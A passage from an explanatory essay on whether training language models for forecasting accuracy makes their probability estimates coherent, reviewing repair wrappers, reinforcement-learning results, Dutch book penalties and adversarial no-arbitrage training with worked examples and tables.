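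If incoherence were a major cause of bad forecasts, repairing it should noticeably improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program they wrapped around GPT-4o mini. When someone asks for the probability of rain, for example, the program also gets the model's probability of no rain, works out the coherent pair that the imaginary trader would choose, and returns the new probability of rain. It can then repeat the process on its own forecasts.

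The program made forecasts more coherent on whichever check it used for the repair. The improvement was largest for negation, smaller for rewordings, and smallest for a check based on the law of total probability. Using negation and rewording together improved coherence on both. But the program did not reliably improve coherence on the other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

The program doesn't guarantee coherence even on a check it targets. Suppose a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for three wordings of a question, and the program pairs each wording with the next. The first two forecasts become about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ.

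The lack of improvement in accuracy is compatible with the dominance theorem, which covers only the total penalty for a whole set of credences. If the weather system's credences in rain and no rain move from 0.6 each to 0.5 each, someone who asked only about rain gets a worse forecast on a wet day, because the Brier penalty for that answer rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

The repair experiment tests whether coherence brings accuracy, but the prediction about AI is that accuracy brings coherence. A better test would be to improve a model's accuracy and measure how its coherence changes.

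### Training for accuracy

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 52,000 open-ended questions generated from news reports, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

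For yes-or-no questions, the reward was minus the Brier penalty. For open-ended questions, the model gave an answer and its confidence q that the answer was right. Its reward was

R = 2c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This is the reward that Damani and colleagues used, plus an extra point for being correct. The extra point encourages guesses on hard questions. If an answer has a 5% chance of being right and the model says so, its average reward is 0.0525 with the extra point and only 0.0025 without it. Without it, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% when correct answers earned the extra point.

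Both parts of the reward score each question separately, without comparing answers to linked questions. Any gain in coherence is therefore a side effect of training for accuracy. The training improved the model's forecasts. On 302 new questions, its Brier score was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model.

Chandak and colleagues then measured coherence on questions about events up to 2028, using Paleka and colleagues' ten checks and their measure of a trader's guaranteed profit.

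| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" is within its limits | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Two wordings get the same probability | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| The same rule with three events | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
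| Average of all ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Nine of the ten checks improved on this measure, though some only slightly. On a second measure, which compares a model's forecasts with those of a coherent forecaster who estimates probabilities by random sampling, the average error fell by only 4%. Negation got 37% worse on that measure, and the limits on "A or B" got 28% worse. The paper's main text gives overall improvements of 44% and 19% on the two measures, but the results for the individual checks average 15% and 4%.

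This is some support for the prediction, since training for accuracy reduced incoherence that nobody had targeted. But the reduction was small, and the model got worse at following the simplest law of probability, the one for negation. After training, its average error on negation was about as large as if it had given 0.62 to both a claim and its negation. Its scores on the two conditional checks, which had tracked accuracy closely across different models, changed little even though it became much more accurate.

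The improvement might come from the model learning to give lower probabilities in general, rather than from a better grasp of how the questions are related. A forecaster who gave every proposition a probability of 0 would pass nine of the ten checks and fail only negation, so if training lowered the model's probabilities, we would expect better results on most checks and worse ones on negation. The model could easily have picked up this habit from the open-ended questions, where any particular answer is usually wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation, but comparing the model's average probabilities before and after training would be a simple first step.

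The experiment also lacks a useful comparison. Chandak and colleagues trained other versions of the model, some with a reward for correctness alone and others with the Brier term alone, and compared their accuracy and Brier scores. Running the ten checks on those versions would help show whether the scoring rule made the model more coherent or practice at forecasting was enough.

### Training for coherence

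Developers could also reward coherence directly. Andrews proposes penalizing a model by the profit that a bettor could guarantee from its answers. This penalty doesn't depend on which events happen, so developers could invent as many sets of linked events as they liked. Andrews also suggests describing the same events in several ways, so that the penalty covers changes in the model's answers caused by wording. A second model could search for sets of events that the first is likely to answer incoherently.

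Andrews reports no training experiment for this proposal but cites encouraging results from other methods. Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson took language models that had learned from synthetic text and made them more coherent by having them train themselves. Another group trained models to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

A penalty for incoherence can't distinguish true credences from false ones. For credences of p in rain and q in no rain, with the bettor's total payouts limited to $1, the penalty is |p + q − 1| / 2. It is 0 whenever the two credences add up to 1. Suppose rain is 90% likely:

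| Credences in rain and no rain | Dutch book penalty | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1.80 |

The only incoherent pair in the table, 0.9 and 0.2, is almost the most accurate. If training used only the Dutch book penalty, certainty that the day will be dry would score better than this pair.

A model could also pass some checks without using any information about the events. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything passes their checks on negation, rewording and total probability. Adding more kinds of checks would catch this, since three exclusive outcomes can't each have a 50% chance. But no coherence check would catch a model that gave 100% to every claim in a consistent but false description of the world, and 0% to every claim that contradicted it.

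Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models for a different kind of coherence, between their present credences and their later ones. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing their own previous answers. A Bayesian's present credence equals the average of the credences they expect to have later. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4. If it answers A, its credence in A will rise to 0.9, and if it answers B, its credence in A will fall to 0.5. The average is

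0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

This is 0.14 higher than the model's present credence in A, so we can expect that credence to rise even though the model has learned nothing new about the question.

The models' credences drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues trained the models to match their later probabilities from the start, which greatly reduced the drift and had little effect on accuracy. When the trained and untrained versions of Llama had the same number of sample answers in the prompt, training reduced calibration error in four of six comparisons and increased it in the other two.

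This method has the same limitation as a Dutch book penalty, because the training target is the model's own later answer, whether or not that answer is true. A model that was certain of one wrong answer and never changed it would have no drift. Kim and colleagues warn that their method stabilizes false beliefs as well as true ones. The method also doesn't train a model to make its answers to different questions consistent with each other.

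The training objective proposed for LawZero's Scientist AI is more demanding than a Dutch book penalty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires an objective that is 0 for the Bayesian posterior and positive for all other credences. The posterior is the set of credences you get by updating chosen starting credences on the data. If two theories start with credences of 0.5 each, and the data are twice as likely if the first is true, the posterior is 2/3 and 1/3. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would incur no Dutch book penalty because they are coherent, but the Scientist AI objective would penalize them for ignoring the data.

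Coherence then comes from aiming at one coherent set of credences. That set could still be inaccurate if the starting credences were poor or the data misleading. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for Scientist AI, argues that larger networks and more computation should bring a system closer to the posterior, partly because the system can train on examples it generates itself. These claims are about an ideal objective, and we would have to measure trained models to find out how close real systems get.

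### Comparing the two kinds of pressure

Dragonevskiy's experiments in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* help separate the effects of training for coherence from those of training for accuracy. He first tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their answers to questions in a single format were already fairly coherent. But an adversary could combine bets on claims and their negations, or on the same claim in different formats, to guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked.

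He then trained models against an adversary that always found the best bets of the kinds it could make. The guaranteed profit from bets on a statement and its negation fell about a hundredfold. The models also became more coherent on a more complex pattern that the adversary had not checked, although the theory behind the method had predicted otherwise. But half of the runs ended with uninformative credences, a failure we would expect from a penalty that does not depend on what is true.

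Adding a calibration term fixed this problem without reducing the models' accuracy on the task. But a calibrated model can still be incoherent, as Matta and colleagues also stress, so calibration alone might not have been enough.

Dragonevskiy tested this by training with the calibration term but no adversary. The guaranteed profit from negation fell by a factor of only about 2.4. The improvement in consistency between question formats came from the adversary. Calibration is only one part of accuracy, so this is only a partial test of the prediction. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model for accuracy, that also removed only part of its incoherence. Models of this size seem to need specific training to be coherent across separate questions.

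Against the adversary, the 7-billion-parameter model's incoherence fell almost to zero. But the model was also almost completely certain on most questions, so some of the measured coherence may come from overconfidence.

Frontier models provide better evidence for the prediction. The two most coherent models in *Latent Coherence* had average errors of less than two percentage points without the kind of training proposed for Scientist AI. Training for general capability may therefore improve coherence much more in large models than it has in small ones. However, outsiders don't know whether these models were trained on sets of linked probability questions. To find out whether capability was enough, a developer would have to measure coherence at several points while training a large model and report which training tasks rewarded consistent answers.
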